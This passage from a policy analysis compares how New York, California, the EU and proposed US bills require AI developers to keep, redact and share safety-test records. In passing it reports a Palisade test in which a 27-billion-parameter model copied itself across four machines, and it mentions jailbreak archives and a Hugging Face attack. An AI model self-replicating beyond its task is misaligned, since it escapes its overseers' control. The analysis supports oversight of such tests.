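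The bill also lets a developer postpone its public report if it first releases a model in confidence for security reasons, as long as it sends the report to the Under Secretary. A limited release like that of Claude Mythos Preview might qualify. Officials would then have the report while outside researchers were still working from the company's announcements.

Illinois's SB 315 also provides for audits of developers, starting in 2028. As with the federal bill, how useful these audits are for checking a demonstration depends on whether the auditor may examine the tests or only confirm that the company followed its procedures.

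### The rules compared

The last column of this table concerns public versions. The original New York clause is included for comparison.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long | Who can see it | What it may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 clause | Tests and results, in enough detail to repeat the procedure | Deployment plus five years | Nobody named in the clause | Not applicable, as the clause did not require publication |
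| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Information it redacted from published documents | Five years | Nobody named | Trade secrets and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance |
| California's SB 53 | Information it redacted from published documents | Five years | Nobody named | Much the same |
| EU Code of Practice | A detailed description of evaluations and results | At least ten years after release | The AI Office | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
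| FRONTIER Act, release reports (proposed) | Information it redacted | At least five years | The Under Secretary | As in New York, plus the developer's risk-prevention mechanisms |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (proposed) | The verifier's full report and supporting materials | At least five years | The verifier, the Under Secretary and the Attorney General | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, personal information and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security |

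Only the first and fourth rows describe a duty to keep a record of the test itself. An auditor with the original New York records and access to the model could probably have repeated the test. An AI Office official could probably understand a test and rebuild something similar. Someone relying on the state laws now in place could do either only if the developer had volunteered the details.

The federal bill would also let the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general challenge a redaction in a verification report as too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to review the redaction and could read the full report in private. New York and California require developers to justify redactions but provide no comparable review.

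### Demonstrations that no rule covers

These rules apply to developers, and the FRONTIER Act would add the auditors and verifiers that developers hire, but many other organisations also publish demonstrations. Fudan University and Palisade Research tested self-replication, New York University built PromptLock, and Semgrep and Vidoc Security tried to match Mythos Preview's results. No AI safety law required any of them to keep records. These rules don't require the UK's AI Security Institute to keep records either. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research, even if they train a frontier model themselves.

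Small models also fall outside the American rules. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text, by a common rule of thumb. A model with 27 billion parameters, such as the one that copied itself across four machines in Palisade's test, would need more than 600 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, far more than developers are known to use. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that computation, which would still take about 60 trillion tokens. Because these thresholds depend on training computation, a developer may have no duty to tell regulators about a small model that has already done something alarming.

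The law only partly covers unreleased models. The state laws require a public report when a developer *deploys* a model, which means making it available for others to use. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, so it would have appeared, at most, in the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Misuse reports, such as Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign, also come after a model's release and don't have to meet any documentation standard.

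Anyone writing a threat assessment that cites a university or a security company therefore has to ask whether records exist. Funders, journals and government customers could fill some of the gap by requiring records as a condition of payment or publication.

### Should developers have to keep more?

Differences between the rules are a more reasonable complaint for developers than the cost of keeping records. A test of agents can produce thousands of long transcripts, which are expensive to analyse, as the Hugging Face investigators found. But storing them is much cheaper, and companies with revenue above $500 million can afford it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that separate state standards conflict with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. A developer could handle different retention periods by following the longest, but different definitions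 of an incident or a redaction would be harder to handle.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to oppose retention. Prompts and scaffolds can be commercially valuable, but keeping them in a company's own archive doesn't disclose them to competitors. The FRONTIER Act would also let companies require auditors to read material on the premises without copying it. Trade secrets are a stronger reason to oppose sending unredacted reports to a government office, because one breach there could expose several companies' secrets.

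Security is a harder problem because an archive of hazardous questions, expert answers and working jailbreaks would attract thieves, and each additional year of storage adds to the risk. The law could treat these materials differently from the rest of the record. Developers could keep run counts, settings, scoring rules and departures from the plan for the full period, since these are nearly harmless. They could encrypt the hazardous files, store them separately and publish a hash of each. A regulator could approve the early destruction of anything too dangerous to keep.

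Strict record-keeping might also discourage testing. Records can become evidence in a lawsuit, and neither state law requires specific tests, so a developer could reduce its legal risk by running fewer of them. This is a good argument against relying on a retention rule alone. Requiring a minimum set of tests, or a public statement of which dangers the developer had not tested for, would make it harder to avoid creating records by skipping tests.

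The case for keeping test records is strongest for models that are no longer available. Neither state's law requires developers to keep the model itself, and if a developer deletes a retired model, nobody can rerun its tests. The original records would then be the only way to find out whether an alarming result came from a scoring error or a reassuring one from a weak search. New York's original clause would have required developers to keep those records for five years after the model's withdrawal, without requiring them to publish hazardous details.
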